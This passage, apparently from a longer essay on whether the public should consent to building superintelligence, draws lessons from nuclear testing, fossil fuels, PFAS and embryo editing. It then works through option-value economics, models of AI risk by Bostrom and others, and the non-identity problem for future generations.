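Scientists knew early that nuclear testing would spread radioactive material. *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947) estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to pollute the air. Reines's *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb* was part of an effort to judge whether tests were feasible, given their possible effects on the lives, well-being and property of Americans, but not on the lives of foreigners.

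Many of the people most exposed to fallout from American nuclear tests were foreigners. In February 1946 the American military governor of the Marshall Islands asked the 167 people of Bikini Atoll to leave so that the United States could test bombs there. They agreed, though they had little power to refuse and expected to return. Some families went back in the 1970s, but the United States moved them out again in 1978 because they had absorbed too much radioactive caesium from their food. In 1954 fallout from the Castle Bravo test contaminated the inhabited atoll of Rongelap and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests, but the United States continued until 1958.

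Between 1945 and 1980 governments set off more than 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, with a combined force of about 440 megatons, or about 30,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Everyone on Earth was exposed to radiation from the fallout, usually in a small dose. Opposition grew in the 1950s, and parents in St Louis sent in their children's milk teeth so that scientists could measure the radioactive strontium in them. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, but France continued until 1974 and China until 1980. Much of the radioactivity has since decayed, but the tests also produced carbon-14, half of which will still exist in 5,700 years. Public objections helped bring about the 1963 agreement, but only 18 years after the first test, and the agreement was easier to reach because few governments had nuclear bombs.

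### Coal, oil and gas

The world came to run on fossil fuels without anyone deciding that it should. Over more than two centuries, factory owners, railways, power companies and households chose coal, oil or gas for ordinary reasons, and few of these choices mattered much alone. A family that refused to burn coal still could not avoid the change in the climate. There was also no moment when anyone could have held a vote, and voters in 1800 would not have understood a question about the climate.

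People learned only gradually that burning fossil fuels warms the planet. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5 or 6 °C, but he expected this to take thousands of years. Scientific advisers warned President Johnson about the warming in 1965, and the climate scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that it had begun. More than half of all fossil-fuel emissions have occurred since 1990, so ignorance excuses less than half of the total.

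Atmospheric carbon dioxide has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialization to about 425. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has estimated that 15% to 40% of emitted carbon dioxide will stay in the air for more than a thousand years. Later generations could remove some of it, at great expense. They have also inherited the wealth, medicine and transport that fossil fuels helped to pay for, but not in proportion to the damage. Africa, for example, has produced only about 3% of historical emissions.

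### PFAS

PFAS are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals used in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. Their carbon-fluorine bonds are so strong that natural processes barely break some of them down. 3M began making them in the late 1940s. In 1975 two academic scientists told the company that they had found what looked like one of its chemicals in ordinary donated blood. 3M waited until 1998 to tell the US Environmental Protection Agency how widespread the contamination was, and announced in 2000 that it would phase out PFOS, one of the main compounds. By then almost every American had PFAS in their blood.

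People could not have refused chemicals they did not know about. The damage has proved partly reversible. Average levels of PFOS in Americans' blood have fallen by more than 85% since 2000, but the chemicals remain in soil, groundwater and the oceans. In Pols and Romijn's terms, the contamination is irreversible for a town that cannot afford to clean its water, even if a rich country could clean some of its own. Lead in petrol and the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer followed a similar course, with bans coming long after sales began.

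### Demanding agreement first: heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that any resulting child can pass the change on. In 2015 Chinese scientists reported editing human embryos. They succeeded with only four of 86, according to Antarctica Journal's *Gene editing*. Jennifer Doudna, who helped invent the CRISPR technique they used, warned that most of the public "does not appreciate what is coming".

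In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to use gene editing to make babies until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence also combines a scientific condition with a public one. The summit's organizers did not say how anyone would recognize a consensus or who would declare it. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies softened the public condition, saying that trials for serious diseases might be permissible under strict rules and calling for continuing public discussion.

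In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had produced twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had not consulted the public, and the consent form he gave the parents described the work as an AIDS vaccine project. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, but only after the children had been born. Three such children are publicly known, and they may one day question whether their parents could consent on their behalf.

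In May 2025 three organizations, including the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing, but research continued. In June 2026 a team at Columbia University edited early embryos with notable precision using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA, according to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*. Tangermann's *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (2026) reported that other scientists feared a rush to follow. The method still makes mistakes. Centrum.cz's *Vědci opravili gen v lidském embryu* describes a study in *Nature* that changed every copy of a cholesterol gene in some embryos but also found unintended changes elsewhere, differences between cells of the same embryo and rare damage to chromosomes.

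At least two American start-ups now want to edit embryos, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Cathy Tie, chief executive of one of them, Origin Genomics in New York, hopes that safety data will persuade Congress to lift the ban that stops regulators from considering trials. She argues that it would be unethical not to pursue a safe technique that could help hundreds of millions of people. The Stanford law professor Hank Greely thinks the real number is tiny, since most couples at risk can already screen their embryos for the disease. NPR describes a woman who had most of her large intestine removed at 13 because of an inherited condition. She and her husband have been trying for years to have a child without it, so screening has not been enough for them so far.

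TecnoAndroid also mentions a European poll, published in July, in which more people supported embryo editing than opposed it. That is hardly a broad consensus, but nobody has defined the term, so a company could claim to have one while critics dispute it indefinitely. R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist, worries that clinics will open in countries with looser rules.

Even so, more than ten years after the summit, no clinic openly offers the procedure. Laws in dozens of countries, the threat of prison and professional disgrace probably explain more of this than the wording about consensus. Restraint also required relatively little sacrifice, because few patients needed the technique and no government thought a rival would gain a decisive advantage by editing embryos first. AI developers are under much more pressure, so the example shows that societies can hold back a technology until the public agrees,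 but not that they could do so with superintelligence.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Several of these cases illustrate a difficulty that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A society can easily control a technology while it is new, but does not yet know which effects it will need to control. By the time the effects are clear, people and industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Banning fossil fuels would have been easier in 1800, before anyone knew they would warm the climate, than it is now that the danger is widely understood.

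The dilemma fits PFAS and the atomic bomb less well, because some people knew about the dangers early. 3M had evidence of widespread contamination more than twenty years before it told regulators, and Franck's group predicted the arms race before anyone had used the bomb. In those cases, a rule requiring people to disclose what they knew, or officials who listened to them, would have helped more than better forecasting.

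Collingridge thought that, since forecasts are unreliable, decision-makers should prefer options that are easy to correct and watch for signs that they were wrong, rather than simply stop new technologies. Voters in the example referendum would decide while the technology was easy to control but poorly understood. That is the better time to decide if they can revise the decision later, but under the example act they could not.

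### Whether missing consent in the past excuses it now

Technologies that people refused usually stayed small, so they are missing from lists of major technologies. This is part of the problem with the argument, which a defender of the AI industry might make, that no major technology ever had the public's consent and so it is arbitrary to ask for it now. In 1958, for example, the US Atomic Energy Commission planned to dig a harbour in Alaska with nuclear explosions. The Iñupiat residents of Point Hope, a nearby village, voted to oppose the plan, and the commission shelved it in 1962. Opposition like theirs is part of the reason few people have heard of nuclear excavation.

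Even if no public had ever been asked to approve a new technology, that would not make it right to proceed without asking. At Nuremberg, lawyers for the Nazi doctors pointed to American experiments on prisoners, and the judges still convicted 16 of the 23 defendants. Precedent is a much stronger argument that asking the public is impractical. People can only approve a decision that someone is in a position to make, and nobody was in a position to decide about fossil fuels as a whole.

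Whether the public could vote on superintelligence depends largely on whether it would arrive through a single decision, like the Trinity nuclear test, or spread gradually, like coal. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organizations will adopt AI gradually, there may be no single decision to put to voters. At present, a few companies with very large data centres do most of the development, and a government could name them in a statute. It is therefore reasonable to put the question to the public now, though this may become harder if the cost of training keeps falling.

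It also does not follow that all these omissions were wrong, though some were. The United States wronged New Mexicans by exposing them to fallout without warning, and it wronged the people of Bikini by making them leave their home under an agreement they could hardly refuse. Manufacturers wronged the public by selling PFAS for years while withholding evidence about the chemicals. But a Manchester mill owner who burned coal in 1820 could not have known about global warming, so he did nothing wrong by not asking anyone about it.

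The absence of public approval is not always the main wrong. If bombing Hiroshima was wrong, it was wrong because it killed civilians, and an American referendum would not have made it right. A Gallup poll in August 1945 found that 85% of Americans approved of the bombing. Secrecy also had a justification while Germany might have been building a bomb, since a public vote would have informed the enemy. That justification was weaker after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Trinity test.

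People who look back on such decisions are a biased sample too. In 2015 the Pew Research Center found that 56% of Americans but only 14% of Japanese thought the atomic bombings were justified. By 2025 only 35% of Americans thought so, while 31% thought they were not justified and the rest were unsure. Neither survey could include those who died in Hiroshima. With fossil fuels, the people best placed to write the history mostly live in the countries that gained the most. Later approval therefore comes disproportionately from people who did well, which weakens it as evidence of how things turned out, apart from the question of whether it could count as consent.

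Survivorship bias is total for a risk like the ignition of the atmosphere. If the physicists had been wrong, nobody would have been left to criticize them, so human survival is little evidence of whether the gamble was reasonable. The evidence that it was safe has to come from the physics. Similarly, if a superintelligent system could cause extinction, several years without a disaster would be reassuring about ordinary faults, but much less so about a failure that could happen only once.

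### The example vote in this company

The example vote is better than most of these decisions because its voters know there is a choice and can refuse. Hutchins, the families near Trinity and the people who drank contaminated water had no such chance. But a fair domestic vote would not have helped the Marshall Islanders, and the example vote also leaves out foreigners.

The voters would also rely on what the developer chose to tell them, much as regulators relied on 3M. Even in an otherwise fair campaign, the company could withhold the most important evidence. Before the referendum, Parliament could require the developer to give its safety evidence to independent scientists and let them publish their disagreements. Nobody outside the Manhattan Project could review its calculation about the atmosphere in this way, though such a review would not have required a vote.

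## Working out what it is worth to wait

An independent review of the developer's safety evidence would take time, and while the country waited for the results, it would go without whatever good a superintelligent system could do. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, at first for forests and wild land that nobody could restore after development. They found that postponing an irreversible choice is often better, even for people who do not mind taking risks, if they will learn something by waiting and can act on it.

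### Quasi-option value

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced quasi-option value, the value of what someone learns by waiting before an irreversible choice, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a government can flood a wild valley for a dam now or in ten years, but can never restore it. Nobody knows how much people will value the valley in future, so a simple cost-benefit analysis would replace that unknown value with its average. This leaves out an advantage of waiting, which is that the government can learn more and then build the dam only if the valley does not prove precious. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy would generally restrict the irreversible activity to some extent.

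In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Claude Henry studied a plan for a Paris ring road that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, so there is a case for waiting even if they are neutral about risk.

The argument also counts against giving up an option for good. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that yields 320 if it is kept and turns out to contain valuable genetic information, but only 60 if it is kept and does not. Clearing it later yields 140 in either case. An owner who waits to find out can get 320 or 140, while one who has promised to keep the forest for ever gets 320 or 60. Waiting is better than promising as long as clearing might turn out to be the right choice. A truly permanent ban on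 superintelligence would have the same defect as the promise if a safe system is possible. The American and British bills avoid it only because later legislators could repeal them.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the mathematics. Let B₀ be the future benefit of leaving the land wild and B₁ the future benefit of developing it. An owner who will know both before choosing expects E[max(B₀, B₁)], the average of the larger benefit in each case. An owner who will learn nothing expects max(E[B₀], E[B₁]), the larger of the two averages. The first figure is never smaller than the second, and the difference is the quasi-option value. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value is related to, but not the same as, the value of information in the decision as a whole.

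Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In their example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal odds, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now has an expected net value of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises increases that to $773, even though the firm loses a year's sales. The firm has something like a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price, and it gives up that option when it builds. Building now can therefore be a mistake even when it looks profitable on average.

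### A worked example

Suppose a superintelligent system has an 80% chance of bringing the country benefits worth 100 and a 20% chance of doing damage worth 300. The units are arbitrary and cover lives as well as money. The expected value of building now is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, so if the public had to choose between building now and never building, it should build.

Now suppose the country could wait five years, and that the delay would cut the benefits from 100 to 90. If it learned nothing in that time, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 = 12. If it learned for certain whether the system was safe, it would build only a safe one, and waiting would be worth 0.8 × 90 = 72. The quasi-option value is the difference, 60, which equals the expected damage the country would avoid by not building an unsafe system.

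Waiting may not reveal the truth, so let *q* be the chance that it does. Waiting is then worth 12 + 60*q*, which exceeds 20 when *q* is more than about 0.13. The same formula applies to a test that always passes a safe system and catches a dangerous one with probability *q*, so even a poor test could justify the delay. A test that caught half of the dangerous systems but wrongly failed a tenth of the safe ones would make waiting worth about 35.

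Moderate changes to the figures do not reverse the result. With full learning, waiting is still better as long as the delay destroys less than three quarters of the benefits. With the benefits at 90, waiting is better as long as the chance of disaster is above about 3%.

Fisher argued that Arrow's and Dixit's concepts are equivalent, but here they give different numbers. The 60 is what information is worth to a country that has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck would compare waiting with the best choice for a country that expected to learn nothing, which is to build now for 20, and get 52. The two measures agree only when a country would wait even if it expected to learn nothing. For voters choosing between building and waiting, 52 is more useful because it is what they would lose by building now.

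### Rivals and other costs of waiting

A rival country might build its own system first. Suppose the rival's system would be a gamble worth −40 to this country, as it would be if, for example, the odds of disaster were the same but success abroad brought this country benefits of only 25. If *r* is the chance that the rival builds during the wait, fully informed waiting is worth 72(1 − *r*) − 40*r*, which exceeds 20 only while *r* is below about 0.46. If there is only an even chance of learning the truth, the limit falls to about 0.27. On these figures, a country that expects to learn little and has a close competitor should hurry.

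But the calculation assumes that building first would stop the rival or make its system harmless. If the rival would build anyway, the country faces much of that danger whatever it does and gains less by hurrying. Both governments can reason this way, each treating the other's haste as a reason for its own. An agreement to wait would then be worth more to each than any prediction of what the other would do.

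Waiting can also do harm even when there is no rival. The OECD gives the example of global warming, where postponing action allows research to continue but also lets the damage grow. The money spent on prevention may be impossible to recover, and the warming may be impossible to reverse. According to the chapter, delay has no benefit if there is nothing to learn.

Economists have also found exceptions to Henry's result. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that it holds more widely than most people recognized, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. Hanemann found that some of his conclusions change if development can be partial instead of all or nothing. This exception could matter for AI, because a developer may learn things from a limited deployment that it could never learn by waiting. The developer gets that advantage only if it can withdraw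 the limited version, which it cannot do with a published model.

### What economists' models of AI recommend

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model firms in many sectors that can adopt a technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to cause a disaster, after which some sectors could not switch back. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none will come, so the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the damage would be large and would grow in line with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt more slowly, because a disaster would do more damage. Firms adopt too quickly if they do not bear all the damage they cause. A rule that treats all sectors alike helps, but it generally does not fully correct this.

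The model suits damage that people can observe and survive better than it suits extinction.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones calculates how long a planner should run an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. In this basic example, the answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the planner should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to make people about 55 times richer. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling, the planner should stop after four or five years, when the total risk of extinction is about 4%. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would lengthen their lives as well as enrich them.

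*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models an AI that has taken over economic decisions and may or may not share human goals. A planner in the model would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction and, if the risk could not fall to zero, might prefer never to build the system. That preference reverses only if well-being can rise without limit, as it does in the first version of Jones's example, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety. The conclusion therefore depends on whether a vastly richer life would be vastly better, and economists have no special authority to answer that for voters.

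These models treat the risk as given or assume that spending can reduce it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether time would reduce it. He models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, better models and safety research. A regulator promises a ceiling on the monthly risk of losing control of AI, and a limit on delay to keep a rival from taking the lead. Gan takes his numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period from fully automated programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The regulator can allow up to 12 months of delay.

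Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the research would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If the laboratory used all its computing power for this work, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them would take at least 17 of the 30 available months. But nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. If a month of research achieves less than 57% of what Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

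Under the policy he examines most closely, the laboratory spends a year entirely on safety, then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it can follow that path with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for safety research. The policy keeps both promises if research proceeds at 69% or more of the assumed rate. At 69%, it reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers receive nothing for two and a half years and lose 13% of the value of five years' services.

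If safety research achieves nothing, some ways of slowing down make matters worse. The laboratory's existing models are already dangerous, and slower development exposes the world to each of them for longer. In that case, rules that reserve computing power for customers and safety raise the probability of catastrophe in Gan's scenario by about five percentage points, though he describes his figures as judgments, not estimates. In the example vote, too, five years of waiting would help only if somebody did the safety research, and the example act does not require anyone to do it.

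### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to draw attention to the dangers of the technology, has since made the best-known case against a long wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die each day. He counts only people alive today and assumes a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for particular people. He sets aside that view's difficulties with future people, along with subjects such as the moral status of digital minds.

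His first model compares launching now with never launching. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years. A launch that kills everyone with probability *x* therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%.

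That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would allow a risk of 33%. Many people also care less about years in the distant future. Bostrom considers a discount rate of 3% a year. By his formula, this lowers the acceptable risk in the choice between now and never from 97% to 44%, if life afterwards is no better in quality than life today.

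He then considers delaying the launch while safety research reduces the risk. If *m₀* is today's yearly death rate, *m₁* the rate after a successful launch and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to (*m₀* − *m₁*)/(*m₀* + *r*). Before that point, another year of research saves more expected life than is lost to ordinary deaths, and after it the reverse is true. The table shows the best delay by this formula, without discounting.

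| Risk of extinction if launched today | Research cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Slow research can shorten the best delay, because there is little to gain by waiting. If research achieved nothing, a launch with a 95% chance of killing everyone would still be better than never launching, since a 5% chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average, compared with 40 without a launch. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 19%, even if it started at 80%.

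Bostrom finds that discounting alone lengthens the optimal delay, as does assuming that people value each extra year of a very long life a little less than the last. The delay shrinks if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer. It also shrinks if the worst off get priority, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. With each of these changes, he still concludes that long delays make sense only in a minority of cases.

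He also argues that a month of safety research is worth most once a system capable of superintelligence exists but is not yet in general use, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. He expects very fast progress for some weeks or months, somewhat slower progress for about a year, and little after several more years. In his models, the best course is therefore often "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means speeding up development and then pausing for months or a few years before deployment.

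Gan's results partly conflict with this. In his basic scenario, the best time for a year-long safety pause is the start, because what researchers learn early protects every later model. Waiting about nine months before pausing is better only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early becomes obsolete. Even then, the chance of catastrophe is only slightly lower, at 27% instead of 30%.

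In one version of his model, Bostrom includes tests that a risky system is more likely to fail. The best policy is then to launch soon if a system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it keeps failing, rather than to set a launch date in advance. This is another example of quasi-option value, and he says the tests are valuable only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. The tests he imagines can distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but not a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

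Bostrom does not claim that his models settle policy. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work to less cautious countries or military programmes. Computing power could also build up during the pause and cause a sudden jump when it ended, or a temporary ban could become permanent. He considers a pause by a developer that is ahead of its rivals relatively attractive because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but he notes that the current leader is only a few months ahead.

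### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes Bostrom for counting only the living and for measuring their well-being instead of asking what they want. He suspects that most people would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance that AI would kill everyone in 2030. A government could test this guess with a survey. Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent, but he would not require everyone's agreement, because that would amount to a ban. The 18.9 million people who approved in the example vote are far short of that majority.

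The comparison with surgery faces the same objection. Like the kidney donor, a heart patient risks only her own body, but here one group of patients would impose the operation on everyone, including healthy children and people who had refused.

Averages can also hide who bears the losses. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk of extinction could instead represent the share of humanity that dies at launch. Then a launch certain to kill 97% of people would be worthwhile if the remaining 3% lived for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Few people who accepted the original argument would accept this version, so something besides the arithmetic must have persuaded them.

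Bostrom says he takes one viewpoint among several and leaves the others for later work. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom disown reckless advice while still encouraging it. He worried in particular that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would read Bostrom's work as a reason to race. But in September 2026, Amodei argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities to gain a year or two for safety research.

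In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom gave almost the opposite advice, concluding that safety mattered far more than speed. He counted everyone who might ever live, including the inhabitants of distant galaxies, and estimated that each second of delay in settling space would prevent about 100 trillion possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades loses a tiny part of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

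The two papers are consistent, because the earlier one already acknowledged that people who care only about the living have more reason to hurry. But the same author's reasoning can support a delay of eight months or of millions of years, depending on whose lives count.

### Who benefits from waiting

Few voters hold either of these extreme positions, but only people alive now make the decision, and much of the benefit of waiting goes to future people. Suppose that, in the worked example, people alive now would receive 60 of the 100 in benefits, suffer 30 of the 300 in damage, and bear the whole cost of the delay. Future people would receive the other 40 in benefits and suffer the other 270 in damage. The table compares building now with fully informed waiting.

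| | People alive now | Future people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 42 | −22 | 20 |
| Wait and learn | 40 | 32 | 72 |

Voters who thought only of themselves would narrowly prefer to build now, so even an accurate count of their votes would not show that waiting is worth more than three times as much overall.

This split is invented. It fits a lock-in, or a dependence on AI that becomes intolerable only after most of the voters have died. It would not fit a sudden extinction, which would kill the voters too and so give them a strong reason of their own to wait. Many voters also care about their descendants. Bostrom thinks that concern for younger relatives, which favours delay, and concern for older ones, which favours haste, may roughly cancel out, but that balance includes only people who already exist.

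Even a little concern for later generations would change Bostrom's results. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, his formula puts the best delay for the living at 8 months, which gives them an average of about 1,120 more years of life. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait almost 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. A vote only on whether to build would not show whether they would make that sacrifice.

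The voting age also biases the result towards an early launch. With the same starting risk, the formula favours an immediate launch for someone who can expect to live ten more years, but a wait of more than five years for a child who can expect 70, and only the first can vote in the example referendum. Such children already exist and could be asked in a few years, so the argument holds even if one doubts that future people can have a complaint.

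### The lives that delay costs

Supporters of building now can reply with Sunstein's point that waiting also causes irreversible losses. In a country of 60 million, around 600,000 people typically die each year, so about 3 million would die during a five-year delay, whether or not they were consulted in the example vote. Those who died would lose much more than a tenth of the benefits.

The worked example includes this loss in the fall from 100 to 90. A reader who finds that fall too small can increase it, but the value would have to drop to 75 before building now became better than fully informed waiting. Not all of the 3 million deaths belong in the calculation, because the system would have to work and then produce treatments that passed their trials and reached patients in time. Bostrom does not expect medical advances from AI just short of superintelligence to reduce death rates quickly,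 because trials and worldwide distribution take years. A fully capable system might be faster, but he does not explain how it would get new drugs to everyone within five years.

The deaths also differ morally. People who die of cancer while a country waits are killed by a disease, whereas people killed by a superintelligent system die because their country permitted the system. Doctors sometimes give dying patients unproven drugs, since the patient who hopes to benefit also takes the risk. A dying voter has as much reason as anyone to want superintelligence, but that does not entitle her to impose the risk on everyone else. Those who think a government should save as many lives as it can will give this distinction less weight and decide by the size of the risk.

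Medical progress could also reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom accepts that if effective treatments for ageing came without superintelligence, a much longer delay could be worthwhile, because most people alive would still be there to benefit. He calculates that if people could be confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, 50 years of further safety research would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year delay does now. A parliament that chose to wait could therefore spend heavily on medical research and use existing AI systems to help with it. That would partly answer the objections of the patients who lose most from the delay.

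### Waiting as an option on the ballot

The example referendum offered voters only a choice between building and not building. Someone who wanted to wait five years for better evidence had to vote no alongside people who never want superintelligence, or vote yes and hope that the developer would be careful. The 60% majority therefore cannot show whether the public wanted the system now. The drafters could have added a third option that permitted building only after independent scientists had tested a finished system and published their results.

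The country gives up its option when the act passes, before the developer has built anything. The developer might then take several years to build the system, but this delay is not the waiting period that economists recommend, because information has quasi-option value only if someone can act on it. Under the example act, even alarming test results in the third year would change nothing unless parliament passed a new law.

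## Deciding whether people not yet born can object

Suppose the example vote takes place in 2026, and a girl called Nadia is born in the same country in 2090. She is healthy and comfortable, partly thanks to medicines that the superintelligent system discovered. But the system and its owners make every important public decision, and she cannot change that. She wishes the voters had waited for better evidence. Her natural complaint, that they left her worse off than she would otherwise have been, is almost certainly false, because if they had voted no, she would never have been born.

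Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Thomas Schwartz raised it in *Obligations to Posterity* (1978) and Gregory Kavka in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982). Parfit gives the fullest treatment in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Bostrom set the problem aside when he calculated how long to delay superintelligence, but we can't decide whether the voters wronged Nadia without addressing it.

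### How the problem arises

The argument starts from the fact that each person grew from one egg and one of millions of sperm. If a couple had conceived a few seconds earlier or later, a different sperm would almost certainly have reached the egg. Parfit wanted a claim that nobody would dispute, so he allowed a wide margin and claimed that anyone not conceived within a month of when they actually were would never have existed. He said only that this is true as a matter of fact, so people who disagree about what personal identity consists in can all accept it.

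Large policies change when people conceive, and with whom, because they affect jobs, incomes, bedtimes and who meets whom. Parfit thought that after one or two centuries, nobody in a community would have existed under a different policy. He asked how many of us could claim that we would still have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars.

In Derek Parfit's main example, a community chooses whether to deplete or conserve its resources. Depletion would make life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. The people in those later centuries would still have lives worth living, and none of them would have existed under conservation. Philosophers disagree about whether causing someone to exist can benefit that person, but either way, a life worth living is not worse for that person than never existing. Depletion is therefore not worse for anyone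 who ever lives.

On the person-affecting view, the community has no reason to avoid depletion for the sake of those later centuries. Schwartz accepted much of this, concluding that people owe their distant descendants no such sacrifices, though they may owe them to contemporaries who care about posterity. Parfit found the conclusion very implausible and rejected the person-affecting view instead. Kavka's example makes the conclusion even harder to accept. A couple agrees, for $50,000, to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and without the contract the couple would have had a different child or none. If only harm to particular people counts, the couple has done nothing wrong.

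The problem does not arise just because the people affected live later. Parfit imagines someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. If leaving the glass did not affect who was born, the same child would have walked through the wood unhurt without it, so the person who left it harmed her in the ordinary way.

### Children, Nadia and the people who never exist

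Most of the 15 million residents who are not registered for the example vote would be children. They exist whatever the result, so the voters can harm them in the ordinary way, as they can harm people abroad. A five-year-old at the time of the vote would be 69 in 2090. If the public had lost its power to the system by then, so would she, and she could truthfully say that a no vote would have been better for her. The non-identity problem therefore does not rule out complaints about a lock-in that begins within about 80 years of the vote. It matters most for effects that arrive after everyone alive at the vote has died.

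Nadia is in a different position. A referendum on superintelligence would probably change who was born much faster than Parfit's economic policies would. People staying up late to watch the count would alter the timing of some conceptions, and a new system that changed people's work would alter many more. By 2090, there might be almost nobody under 50 who would have existed if the vote had gone the other way.

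But the non-identity problem gives the voters only a limited defence. It assumes that Nadia's life is worth living. If the system made her life so bad that it was not, many philosophers would say that the voters had harmed her, though David Heyd denies this because he thinks that comparing a life with never existing makes no sense. The problem also covers only choices made before she was conceived, so a government that refuses to restore her vote in 2110 harms someone who already exists. Even a choice made in 2026 might harm her in the ordinary way, as leaving glass in the wood would. Suppose that parliament had two drafts of the act, which differed only in a clause that nobody would use before 2110. Much the same people might be born under either draft, and leaving the clause out could then make Nadia worse off.

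If the system killed everyone, its eight billion victims would have the strongest possible complaint while they were alive. Unlike Nadia, who exists and can comment on the vote, the people who would otherwise have been born later would never exist, so the voters would have deprived nobody in particular of those lives.

### Wrongs that leave nobody worse off

Parfit's main respondents all agree that the ordinary notion of harm covers children already alive, but they disagree about Nadia. Some try to show that the voters wronged her personally without making her worse off.

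James Woodward argued in 1986 that an act can violate someone's right without damaging that person's interests overall. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* retells, an airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the airline still wronged him. Woodward's argument applies to Nadia's complaint, which is about her lack of power, not her standard of living. If people have a right to take part in governing their country, the voters helped to create a regime that was bound to violate her right.

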